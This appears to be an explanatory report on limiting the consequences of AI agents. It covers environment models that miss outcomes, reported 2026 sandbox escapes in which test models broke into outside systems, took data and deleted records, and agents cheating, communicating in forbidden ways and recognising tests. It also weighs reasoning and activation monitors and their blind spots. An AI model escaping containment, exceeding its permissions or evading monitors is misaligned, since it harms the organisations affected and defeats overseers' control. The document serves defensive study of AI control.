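A company can easily miss a rare fault in a small first release. If a fault affects one user in 10,000 at random, the chance that none of the first 1,000 users encounters it is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90 per cent. The company would need about 30,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. No number of early users would reveal a fault that appears only on a later date or in response to a secret key.

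For advice, it is often simpler to restrict what the agent can write. A customer-service agent might choose from 20 replies that a person has read and approved. The filter can then check the exact message the customer will receive, and each reply carries at most 4.3 bits of information. The agent can still choose the wrong reply, but the overseer can work out the worst that each one could do. Questions that fit none of the replies can go to a member of staff. If an overseer needs free text, complex code or training data, and can neither check it nor wait for its effects, they have no comparable way to bound the harm by looking only at consequences.

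## Check that the agent cannot change the environment the bound assumes

An agent can exceed any spending cap if it can edit its filter's settings or pay by a route the overseer never listed. Certificates and undo windows also depend on tools, permissions and surroundings that the overseer treats as fixed. These safeguards can fail because the agent changes those conditions, or because the conditions never matched the overseer's description and a capable enough agent finds the difference.

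### A "write file" call with a missing outcome

Suppose an agent summarises customer records. The filter lets it read the records and write files to a shared folder, and blocks every tool that sends data outside the company. The overseer lists two outcomes for "write file": the computer saves the file, or it returns an error. Neither exposes any data, so the certified risk of disclosure is zero for every policy.

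But the overseer has missed that another program copies one subfolder to the company's public website every night. Any summary the agent saves there becomes public. The filter allows the agent to save it because the call is an ordinary "write file".

The proof behind the certificate contains no mistake. Let $O(s,a)$ be the outcomes that the overseer has listed for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $R(s,c)$ be the outcomes that a particular call $c$ can really have. "Write file" is a single action in the overseer's list, but it covers a different call for every folder, file name and text. The certificate requires that

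$$R(s,c) \subseteq O(s,a)$$

for every state $s$, every permitted action $a$ and every call $c$ of that type. The proof covers the worst choice among permitted actions, but only with the listed outcomes. A call that writes to the published subfolder has an outcome outside $O$, so the condition is false and the theorem gives no limit at all.

The overseer's evidence for this condition depends on the AI model, although the condition itself does not, because the evidence comes largely from calls that earlier agents made. Suppose the old model accidentally saves a file in the published subfolder in one task in ten million. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a day would expect this about once in 27 years. A new model explores the system more thoroughly, finds the nightly program, and sometimes uses it to help colleagues by sharing a summary quickly. If it does so in one task in 100, the company can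 expect ten disclosures a day, even though the filter, the permissions and the text of the certificate are unchanged.

As well as adding "file published" to the list of outcomes, the overseer has to split the action into "write to the published subfolder" and "write anywhere else", then block writes to the subfolder. If the overseer only added the outcome, and had 50,000 logged writes, none of which led to publication, Baheri and Wei's formula would give a worst-case chance of publication of about 1 per cent per write, with 96 pairs of state and action and 95 per cent confidence. But the new model could publish every file it writes by choosing the subfolder each time. The 1 per cent reflects where the old model tended to save its files, which violates the assumption that the environment responds the same way to every policy. Splitting the action and blocking writes to the subfolder brings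 the certified risk back to zero, which is correct unless some other call has an unlisted outcome.

An overseer can check for such outcomes more thoroughly when there are fewer possible calls. If a refund tool accepts only one of 1,000 order numbers and an amount of up to 40 dollars in whole cents, a program could try all 4 million possible calls on a test copy of the shop. A file of only 100 lower-case letters has more than $10^{141}$ possible contents, which is too many to test.

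### Permitted calls that change later ones

A coding agent might have permission to edit any file in a project and to run the project's tests. The overseer lists two possible outcomes of running the tests, pass or fail. But the tests are files in the project, so if the agent edits them, running them executes whatever code it wrote. A permitted edit can therefore make the overseer's list incomplete, even if it was correct when written.

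Let $e_t$ stand for everything at step $t$ that the environment model treats as fixed, such as the filter's code, the permissions, the tools and the other programs that react to the agent's work. The overseer calculates the bound for the initial arrangement $e_0$. The bound covers the whole task if

$$e_{t+1} = e_t$$

after every permitted call. If some part of $e$ can change, the overseer has to move it into the state. For example, a predicate could record that the agent has edited the tests, and the filter could then refuse to run them until a person has reviewed the edit.

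"The agent never changes $e$" is a safety property, so in principle a filter can enforce it. In practice this is circular, because the filter uses the environment model to recognise which calls would change $e$, and that model may be incomplete. The overseer can reduce this problem by keeping the filter, its settings and its records on a separate machine and giving the agent no credentials for that machine. The bound then depends on the separation between the two machines, which is easier to check than the effects of every possible edit.

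### Containment failures in 2026

To test whether a model can attack computer systems, developers often give it practice targets in an isolated environment, or sandbox. They let it do almost anything there because the isolation is supposed to contain the consequences. That assumption failed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more detail on the July incident, in which models under test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand. The failed assumption was that supporting software inside it could do only what its designers intended, so the environment model omitted outcomes of calls the agents could make.

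The agents had first reached the internet on 26 May, and one team at OpenAI noticed some forbidden access around that time. The managers who dealt with an outage of the same software in early July did not know how significant this was. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the software and resumed testing, but the agents soon reached the internet again. Fixing a known gap gives little assurance that the list of outcomes is complete.

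Task difficulty also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent that can finish its work inside the boundary has less reason to look for a way out. Logs of successful, routine work are therefore weak evidence about what the agent will try when a task is impossible.

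In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This improves the policy, but it does not tighten a bound that covers every policy. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that a day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, it had described another model that left a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

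At Anthropic, the isolation was missing from the start. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and traced them to tests involving an outside security company, Irregular. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. One model mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, then downloaded its users' data and deleted records, actions that would have been harmless in a real simulation.

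The search had missed some runs with internet access, and these contained a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September. It happened in January, about six months before the company reported any of the cases. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. If the testers had tried to reach an outside website from inside the environment before each run, they would probably have found the open connection much sooner.

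Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This supports bounding consequences, because a working boundary would have prevented the harm whatever the models believed about their situation. But Anthropic also calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense". The incidents support that view too, since one wrong setting could remove the boundary.

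### The same network against a stronger model

The clearest evidence that a new model can invalidate an old result comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is the hardest it has used for testing. The builders modelled the likely threats, put the design through a security review, and left no deliberate way in.

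On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's two newest models had compromised the test network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face incident, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in five hours and 18 minutes at an estimated cost of 50 dollars. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

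An overseer who had tested this network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a perfect record. That record would have been worthless after a switch to either Astra model, even though nobody had changed the network.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Irregular also tested the earlier of the two Astra models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. So a strong boundary may still hold against current models, but an overseer can't infer that from how well it held against the previous ones.

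### Guaranteed Safe AI

The environments in these tests were artificial, and their builders could in principle have known everything in them. An AI that helps to run a power grid or a clinical trial acts in a world that nobody built. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for extending bounds on consequences to such settings, and the most ambitious attempt to do so. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs could affect the world. It is an environment model on a much larger scale.
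- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example by setting a maximum probability for a blackout.
- A verifier checks a proof that the AI's proposed output meets the specification if the world model is right.

Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set out a plan to build such a system for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, and teams of people would audit the model. Other AI systems would search for proofs, which a small, trusted program would check. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. It was meant to improve on ordinary safety tests, which cover only a finite number of questions and so provide little confidence about the rest. A proof could cover infinitely many starting conditions.

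Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for an open setting. If an AI talks to people, the model has to include how they might react. A model that allows every possible reaction will not support a useful guarantee, but one that excludes some may be wrong. Critics also accuse supporters of inconsistency, because they cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that the approach is feasible but advanced AI in the open world to argue that it is needed. They also say that a system with a real guarantee would not need the monitoring that supporters propose to add.

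In a published reply, supporters argue that a world model has to be sound but need not be precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees could still support a proof that nothing will overheat. Their example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in a simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was hard to model, but three imaginary springs represented it well enough for the robot to play well against people. Supporters acknowledge that nobody has proved a limit on the error this introduces, so the robot is better evidence that simplified models can be useful than that they can support guarantees.

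The reply also proposes ways to rely less on the model. A monitor can compare what happens with what the model predicted, and switch to a trusted fallback if they differ. The verifier can approve the AI's behaviour for a short period at a time, since short-term predictions are easier to get right. And if a proof shows that only one answer meets the specification, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of hidden information. Supporters add that every AI safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that the assumptions in their method are at least written down for people to inspect.

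These arguments answer the complaint that world models can never be exact, but they do less to address omissions. The prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound only if the model includes everything that could raise it above that. In the "write file" example, the list of outcomes left out publication, and making the list vaguer would not have helped unless someone had thought of that possibility. A monitor would have detected the published file only after the harm was done.

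The case for Guaranteed Safe AI is therefore strongest for physical systems in which engineers know the main influences and problems develop slowly enough for a fallback to work, and weakest for conversation. Supporters do not claim it addresses every risk from AI, and they usually aim for narrower specifications than "do what people want".

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's programme no longer aims to make gatekeepers the standard way of deploying AI. In November 2025, it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the original plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple explaining that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

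A new director, Nora Ammann, published a second version of the plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann reports that ARIA has moved 18 million pounds from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

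The change moves the programme towards problems whose environments can be modelled more accurately. A programming language has exact rules, so a proof about code can cover everything the code might do under those rules. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall, proven to work, that would protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

Such a firewall would also help an overseer who relies on consequences alone, because it would replace one assumption about the boundary with a proof. But it would not have helped in Anthropic's four cases if someone had set up the environment without it. Ammann makes the related point that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people still have to examine.

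### How far restricting an AI's options can carry

Carlsmith expects restrictions on an AI's options to work best before superintelligence. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at every intellectual task, so overseers could contain it only by hardening its environment, not by limiting its abilities. Carlsmith thinks containing it this way might be possible in principle, but only with help from something that can anticipate strategies people would never think of.

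That help would probably have to come from other AI systems. Carlsmith distinguishes labour that overseers can trust, such as work by people and much weaker AI systems, from labour they cannot trust, such as work by another copy of the AI they want to contain. An untrusted AI asked to find weaknesses in a boundary might deliberately leave some unreported. Carlsmith considers it very risky to rely on such help against a superintelligence, and more promising to use trusted systems to improve oversight gradually.

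These problems can start before an AI is superintelligent. AI abilities are uneven, so a system that is worse than people at many tasks may still find strategies that people cannot recognise. Zero Energy is a partial example. The Astra models found routes that the network's builders had not planned, but no defenders were present, so the test could not show whether people would have recognised the attacks in progress.

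Carlsmith also argues that an imperfect boundary can still be useful. If escape is difficult and likely to fail, an AI that weighs its chances has less reason to try. This is a reasonable argument for hardening every boundary, but it depends on what the AI wants and how it judges risk, so a deployer who counts on it is no longer relying only on bounding the consequences.

### How to check and retest the boundary

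An overseer can reduce the risk of a false assumption about the boundary with the following steps:

1. **List what the bound treats as fixed.** The list should include the filter and its settings, the agent's permissions and credentials, every network connection, and other software that acts on the agent's output. Name someone responsible for each item. Compare the list with the live system regularly, because a supplier or a colleague can change an item too.
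2. **Trace what happens after each call.** For "write file", find every program and person that reads the folder. If nobody can trace all the effects, give the agent a narrower tool, such as one that saves a summary of limited length to a single location.
3. **Test the isolation from inside.** Before each run, use the agent's own credentials to attempt a harmless action that should be impossible, such as opening an outside website or reading a dummy file in a forbidden folder. A configuration file or a line in the agent's instructions is not evidence that the boundary exists.
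4. **Retest with every stronger model before giving it access.** Let the model look for gaps in a copy of the environment, with as much time and computing power as it will have in use. Include tasks that it cannot complete inside the boundary. Anthropic added a test of this kind after its incidents. Have people and other models look for gaps as well, in case the new model hides what it finds.
5. **Contain the retest more strictly than the deployment.** The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests meant to measure dangerous abilities. The copy should contain no real data or working credentials, and it should have no connection to live systems.
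6. **Treat a clean result as weak evidence.** If a model fails to get out in 12 independent runs, the true rate of escape could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A single escape is enough to prove that the environment model is wrong.
7. **Make sure that no single failure opens the boundary.** OpenAI now builds its network controls so that one compromised component does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. To check this, switch off each barrier in turn in the test copy and confirm that the others still hold. Two barriers that share an administrator's password count as one.
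8. **Suspend the certificate when an observation contradicts it.** An unlisted outcome is enough, even if it did no harm. Decide in advance who can stop the agent, and do not restart it just because someone has fixed the gap that came to light. First look for other calls that could have unlisted effects, correct the environment model, and calculate the bound again.

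## Decide whether to read the model's internals as well

If one of the six conditions fails for some harm, the overseer no longer has a bound that covers every policy and needs another reason to trust the agent. The obvious one is a record of good behaviour in tests and earlier work, but even a long record may not be enough to predict what the agent will do in a new setting. This is the main argument for reading the model's internals.

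### Two agents with the same record

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict from behaviour alone. Its assumptions favour the observer. The agent always takes the action it expects to score best, the observer knows what counts as a good score, and in familiar settings the agent correctly predicts the effects of every action. The only thing hidden from the observer is the agent's world model, its internal picture of what causes what.

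Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, here called tablets and injections. At present, 40 per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of these patients recover with injections, and half recover with tablets. A third of the other patients recover, whichever treatment they get. A hospital now wants to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all healthy blood pressure.

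Two agents could both match these figures exactly and still disagree about the new patients:

| Treatment | Recovery among present patients | New patients, as agent A expects | New patients, as agent B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Injections | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both agents choose injections for the present patients. When the second drug arrives, agent A continues with injections and agent B switches to tablets. More records of the present patients would not help the hospital find out which agent it has.

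The gap in the evidence comes from the 60 per cent of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. For the other 40 per cent, nothing is new, so the records settle what the agent expects. Counting only that group, injections cure at least 40 per cent of all patients and tablets at least 20 per cent. The agent might expect either treatment to cure all of the remaining 60 per cent or none of them. The advantage $\Delta$ that it sees in injections can therefore lie anywhere in the range

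$$0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4 \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; 1 - 0.2 = 0.8.$$

Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the hospital can rule out neither choice. In general, let $z$ be the value that the change imposes, $Y=1$ a good outcome, and $P_d$ the probabilities observed when the agent takes action $d$. If the agent has no other information about each case, the observer can be sure it will not choose action $d^*$ exactly when some other action $d$ satisfies

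$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) - \big[P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}1) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\big] > 0.$$

The first term is the least the agent could expect from $d$, and the bracket is the most it could expect from $d^*$. Prediction becomes easier when the new setting resembles the old one. If more than two-thirds of the present patients had healthy blood pressure, with the same recovery rates in that group, the records would be enough to prove that the agent will choose injections.

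Records from several settings also narrow the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that blood pressure will change, not how, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the records contain.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the agent's forecasts for familiar settings may be slightly wrong, the range in the paper's example is about −0.55 to 0.88. If the agent may also be pursuing its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the measured result is good, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. With no known connection between the two, the range is −1 to 1, and the record is useless for prediction.

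These results are about what overseers can be certain of, and they don't estimate how many real agents resemble agent B. A hospital that had watched many similar agents cope with new drugs might reasonably bet that its own agent is like agent A, but it would still be relying on a guess about the model.

### Predictions and limits

The critique does not apply to a valid limit on what any agent could do. In the example, at least 20 per cent of the new patients will recover whichever treatment each receives, because half of those who already had healthy blood pressure recover with either one. That holds for agent A, agent B and an agent whose goal is to keep patients ill. The guarantee is weak, and to improve it overseers would have to learn more about the environment by testing both treatments alongside the second drug.

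The example also shows how such limits can fail. The hospital's records leave it as uncertain about the treatments as the agent is, since either agent could turn out to be right. A model of the environment learned under old conditions can be wrong under new ones for the same reason that a prediction about the agent can.

So the critique applies whenever a safety argument depends on predicting the agent's choices. Unlike a spending cap, certificates for a single agent and calibrated judges both depend on such a prediction, as does the claim that a model will behave in use as it did in tests.

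### The argument over black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors cannot examine a system rigorously if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Auditors with access to a model's internals can also search for stronger attacks, retrain the model slightly to see what it can do, and study how it produces its answers.

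*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works with any model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim looks weaker since Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even accurate test results mislead the auditor about how it behaves in practice.

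Practice has only partly moved towards what Casper and colleagues wanted. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, report that most outside evaluators still test models through an external interface. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators. An Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised some evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

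Such access may not include the model itself. When evaluators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the July incident, they could not query the model mainly responsible for it. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither published investigation examined that model's activations.

### What reading the reasoning added

The best evidence for reading internals comes from that same incident. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many of its training runs, but it did not run these monitors on the evaluations that went wrong. OpenAI later found that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and about nine days before the alert that started the investigation.

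Reading the agents' reasoning helped because they often wrote down what they were about to do. One noted that its plan was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead, while others recognised the same problem and refused to take part. In a review of earlier training, OpenAI's monitors also found that cheating and forbidden communication between agents had become more common during a run that contributed to the model. The company has since changed how it trains its models, so the evidence was useful for more than stopping one agent.

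The finding has weaknesses. OpenAI tested the monitors after the event, and for its review of past runs it had used hindsight to make them better at spotting this type of behaviour. A monitor designed without that knowledge might have taken longer to spot it. The monitors also read the agents' tool calls, so some of the benefit may have come from those rather than from the reasoning.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, an engineer's commentary, asks why OpenAI did not rely on basic monitoring of network traffic into and out of the sandboxes, which is standard practice and requires no access to a model's reasoning. But an earlier alert would not have guaranteed an earlier response, since staff let the run continue after the 27 June alert.

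A smaller test had similar limits. OpenAI replayed a few internal sessions in which a long-running model had taken unwanted actions, adding a new monitor that could pause the session. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. But the replay used failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it could not show how well the monitor would handle new ones.

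OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its Astra models, it requires them for every use with tools. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if on-call staff do not respond to an alert. This would limit part of the detection time that depends on people.

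### What activation monitors add, and what they cost

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that affects its actions, so OpenAI starts by monitoring the model's internal activity. It uses small detectors called activation classifiers to check this activity for every token (roughly a word or part of a word) the model produces. When a classifier flags something suspicious, automated investigators use more computing power to examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

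The stages matter because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, and ten are harmful. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others would raise nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If an investigator keeps 90 per cent of the correct alerts and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones, staff receive about 18 alerts a day, of which eight are real. Without the investigator, they would have to find nine real cases among more than 1,000 alerts.

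Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues on similar grounds that reading a model's reasoning offers little practical protection, because detecting a problem in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions. Screening transcripts in several stages reduces this difficulty, but each stage can also discard a real case. In the example, the two stages together miss 19 per cent of the harmful sessions.

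OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent extra computing covers the whole system. At that rate, monitoring an agent that uses 10,000 dollars of computing a month would add about 2,000 dollars a month. The percentage varies substantially between workloads, and a business with less specialised software might pay a higher rate. OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so nobody outside the company can calculate the total cost.

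Other work suggests that activations contain useful signals. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, meaning they earn a high score by completing a task in an unintended way. It also reports detectors that can pick up this signal in real time. Goodfire sells tools for reading models, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

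Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their activation translator to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Those agents did better than agents with other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. This is evidence that activations can help an auditor find the cause of a known problem, but weaker evidence that they can help a monitor notice an unknown problem while an agent works.

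### Why internal evidence is not enough either

Anthropic runs monitors based on such translations in production, but Lindsey reports that its interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The translator's training partly explains why. One network turns an activation into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful or readable explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main cases by other methods. An overseer who has to decide within seconds whether to stop an agent may not have time for such checks.

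A complete account of how a model works would be better evidence, but Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from that goal towards methods that can help sooner. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes. An overseer choosing safeguards now should not count on having a full explanation soon.

Written reasoning is easier to read, but it may omit whatever drives an action, and this problem seems to be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is also far better at breaking into networks, so it needs more oversight while one of the easiest forms of internal evidence to obtain is getting weaker. AISI warns that some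 of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many are poorly understood.

Evidence about internals also goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build their translator from copies of the model it reads, so a new model needs a new translator. An activation classifier also needs retraining, or at least retesting, because the same activation pattern may mean something different in another model. If a vendor releases a new model every three months and testing a monitor for it takes a month, an overseer who switches to each one immediately has a tested monitor only two-thirds of the time.

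Even a perfect monitor of a model's intentions would miss honest errors. A model that gives a patient the wrong dose because it misremembered the right one may show no sign of deception in its reasoning or activations. Checking the dose against a table of permitted doses would do more to prevent that harm than any such monitor.

### Which failed condition calls for which evidence

When a condition fails, the overseer should first look for a narrower deployment that restores it. This often takes less work than reading the model's internals, and it brings back a limit that covers every policy. If the task needs the freedom that a narrower deployment would remove, the kind of internal evidence worth adding depends on which condition failed.

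| Failed condition | Narrower deployment to try first | Internal evidence to add if the task does not allow that |
|---|---|---|
| Blockable harm | Approved replies, fixed formats, or outputs with checkable proofs | Reasoning and activation monitors for deliberate deception or sabotage |
| Sound environment model | Fewer tools, with effects that someone can trace | A reasoning monitor for plans that use an unlisted effect |
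| Reversibility | Human approval, or a longer undo window | A monitor fast enough to hold the call before it takes effect |
| Limited speed | Rate limits and a cap on the total | Activation classifiers with slower investigators behind them, to shorten detection |
| True observation | Independent sensors and random checks | Activation tools that look for signs that the model knows a reading is false, which are still experimental |
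| Stable boundary | An offline environment, with the filter on a separate machine | Activation tools that check whether the model recognised a boundary test as a test, and a reasoning monitor for attempts to get out |

The model's written reasoning is the better starting point when the model can't do the task without writing out its steps, because a plan to cause harm is then more likely to appear in the text. Activations matter more when the overseer is worried about what the model leaves unsaid. In both cases, the overseer should measure how often the monitor misses planted examples with the exact model in use, and measure again before switching models.

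If a vendor exposes neither the model's activations nor its full reasoning, the company using it has to narrow the deployment, change vendors or give the task to a person. Narrowing the deployment is also the right remedy for an ordinary fault in the environment, such as an internet connection that someone left open. Reading the model's internals might reveal that it had noticed the connection, but closing the connection removes the danger for every model.

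OpenAI has far better access to its models' internals than any customer, and it still chose to limit what the models can affect. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, describes an offline environment for training and testing its frontier models. OpenAI's November plan is to combine both approaches by containing a model during research, testing its alignment and monitoring it closely when staff use it, and adding further safeguards when the public does.

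How far a company relies on a monitor should depend on how much it could lose. Suppose a coding agent could sabotage a product at a cost of a million dollars, and a monitor stops 90 per cent of planted attempts in tests. The company can use that figure to estimate its expected loss from agents that behave like the ones tested. But the maximum loss is still a million dollars, not 100,000, because a single missed attempt could cause all of it, and an agent with a different policy might evade the monitor every time. If the company could survive that loss, the monitor may make a useful but risky deployment worthwhile. Otherwise, the company should remove the access that makes the loss possible, however well the monitor did in tests.

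## A worked assessment of a customer-refund agent

A fictional online shop wants an AI agent to settle complaints about damaged parcels. All figures here are illustrative. The agent reads customer records, edits three fields in them, and issues refunds of up to $50, at most one every ten seconds. On an ordinary day the shop receives 100 complaints, and the agent would grant 60 refunds averaging $30, or $1,800 in total. The shop's own software then sends each customer one of five standard messages. No filter can check whether a parcel really arrived broken, so the shop needs limits that keep the harm from wrong decisions acceptable.

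### Writing the rules

The shop wants to avoid losing money, exposing customers' data, corrupting their records, and turning away people with a good claim.

Stripe, the payment company, already enforces part of the first rule. According to its *Refund and cancel payments*, refunds go only to the original payment method and can never total more than the original charge. But Stripe allows several refunds on one charge, so an agent limited to $50 per refund could return a $1,200 payment in 24 refunds, in under four minutes. The shop's filter therefore allows only one refund per order.

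Putting the limit in the agent's instructions would not be enough. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which someone asked for an immediate $1,200 refund, which was over the limit. When the refund tool didn't enforce the limit, the refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. A team of specialised agents behaved correctly in 57 of 60, but nothing would have stopped the payment if one of them had requested it.

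The filter also has to check eligibility. The refund tool in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test environment for customer-service agents, checks that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it, and that the amount is no more than the order total. It would still accept a refund on somebody else's order, or one requested after the deadline. The shop's filter therefore looks up these predicates before each refund:

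- The order belongs to the customer who has logged in to complain.
- The shop's policy allows a refund of this amount on this item today.
- The customer paid by card and has not disputed the charge.
- Nobody has refunded any part of the order.

The third is there because Stripe warns that a customer who paid by bank debit may receive the money twice if the shop issues a refund while the bank is handling a dispute.

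The shop first planned to let the agent change email addresses in customer records. This is risky because whoever controls the address can often reset the account's password. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that hackers took over at least 20,225 accounts in spring 2026 through an AI-assisted recovery system. Meta said that the tool itself had worked as intended and blamed a missing check in separate software. The shop instead chooses three safer fields that accept only values from a fixed list: preferred language, newsletter setting and delivery instruction.

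To protect customers' data, the agent gets no tool for sending anything. The standard messages go to the address on file.

No filter can make the agent grant a deserved refund, so the shop gives the agent no way to refuse one. The agent can either grant the refund or pass the case to staff, who answer within a working day. When the filter blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try again, but after four blocked calls in a row the case goes to staff. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example of why it helps to return the reason and allow another try. A filter blocked a refund to a card that the customer had not used for the purchase. The agent explained the rule, and the customer accepted a refund to the original gift card.

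Staff need time to review the cases the filter sends them. In *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a simulated refund agent proposed 847 actions while handling 200 requests. The filter allowed 423, denied 312 and sent 112 to a person, or more than one for every two requests.

These rules need no probabilities estimated from logs, because the filter can check each of them exactly.

### Which losses a correction could recover

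Sorted by Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes, the shop's actions look like this:

| Action | Class | What a later correction can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record | No effect | Nothing to recover, as long as the agent cannot send data out |
| Edit the language or newsletter setting | Restorable | Everything, until the shop next writes to the customer |
| Edit the delivery instruction | Restorable until the parcel leaves | Possibly nothing after that, so the filter blocks edits once staff have packed the parcel |
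| Issue a refund | Hard to recover | The money, if staff cancel in time or the customer pays it back |
| Trigger a standard message | Irreversible | Nothing, so a person approves all five texts in advance |

According to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*, merchants have only "a very short window" to cancel a refund, and for card refunds someone has to do it by hand on Stripe's website. Once the window closes, the merchant has to charge the customer again. If the agent paid 100 wrong refunds of $50 to honest customers and 40 of them returned the money, the shop would recover $2,000 of its $5,000. But an agent with a harmful goal could favour accomplices, who would return nothing, so the shop should assume it will recover nothing.

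The shop sets a spending cap instead of having a person approve every refund. This is reasonable only if the shop can afford to lose the whole amount.

### The exposure

Suppose a member of staff reviews the refunds once a day and the shop sets no cap on their total. Between two reviews, the agent could issue

$$\frac{86{,}400 \text{ seconds}}{10 \text{ seconds}} = 8{,}640 \text{ refunds}, \qquad 8{,}640 \times \$50 = \$432{,}000.$$

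A daily cap of $5,000 replaces that figure. The agent could reach the cap with 100 refunds in under 17 minutes, and the filter would then block the rest.

If the $5,000 allowance renewed at midnight and the reviewer started at 9 a.m., the agent could spend $5,000 just before midnight and $5,000 just after, for a total of $10,000 between reviews. The shop therefore renews the allowance only when the reviewer signs off. Ordinary refunds from Friday to Sunday come to $5,400, so staff would have to handle the last $400 themselves or sign off on Saturday.

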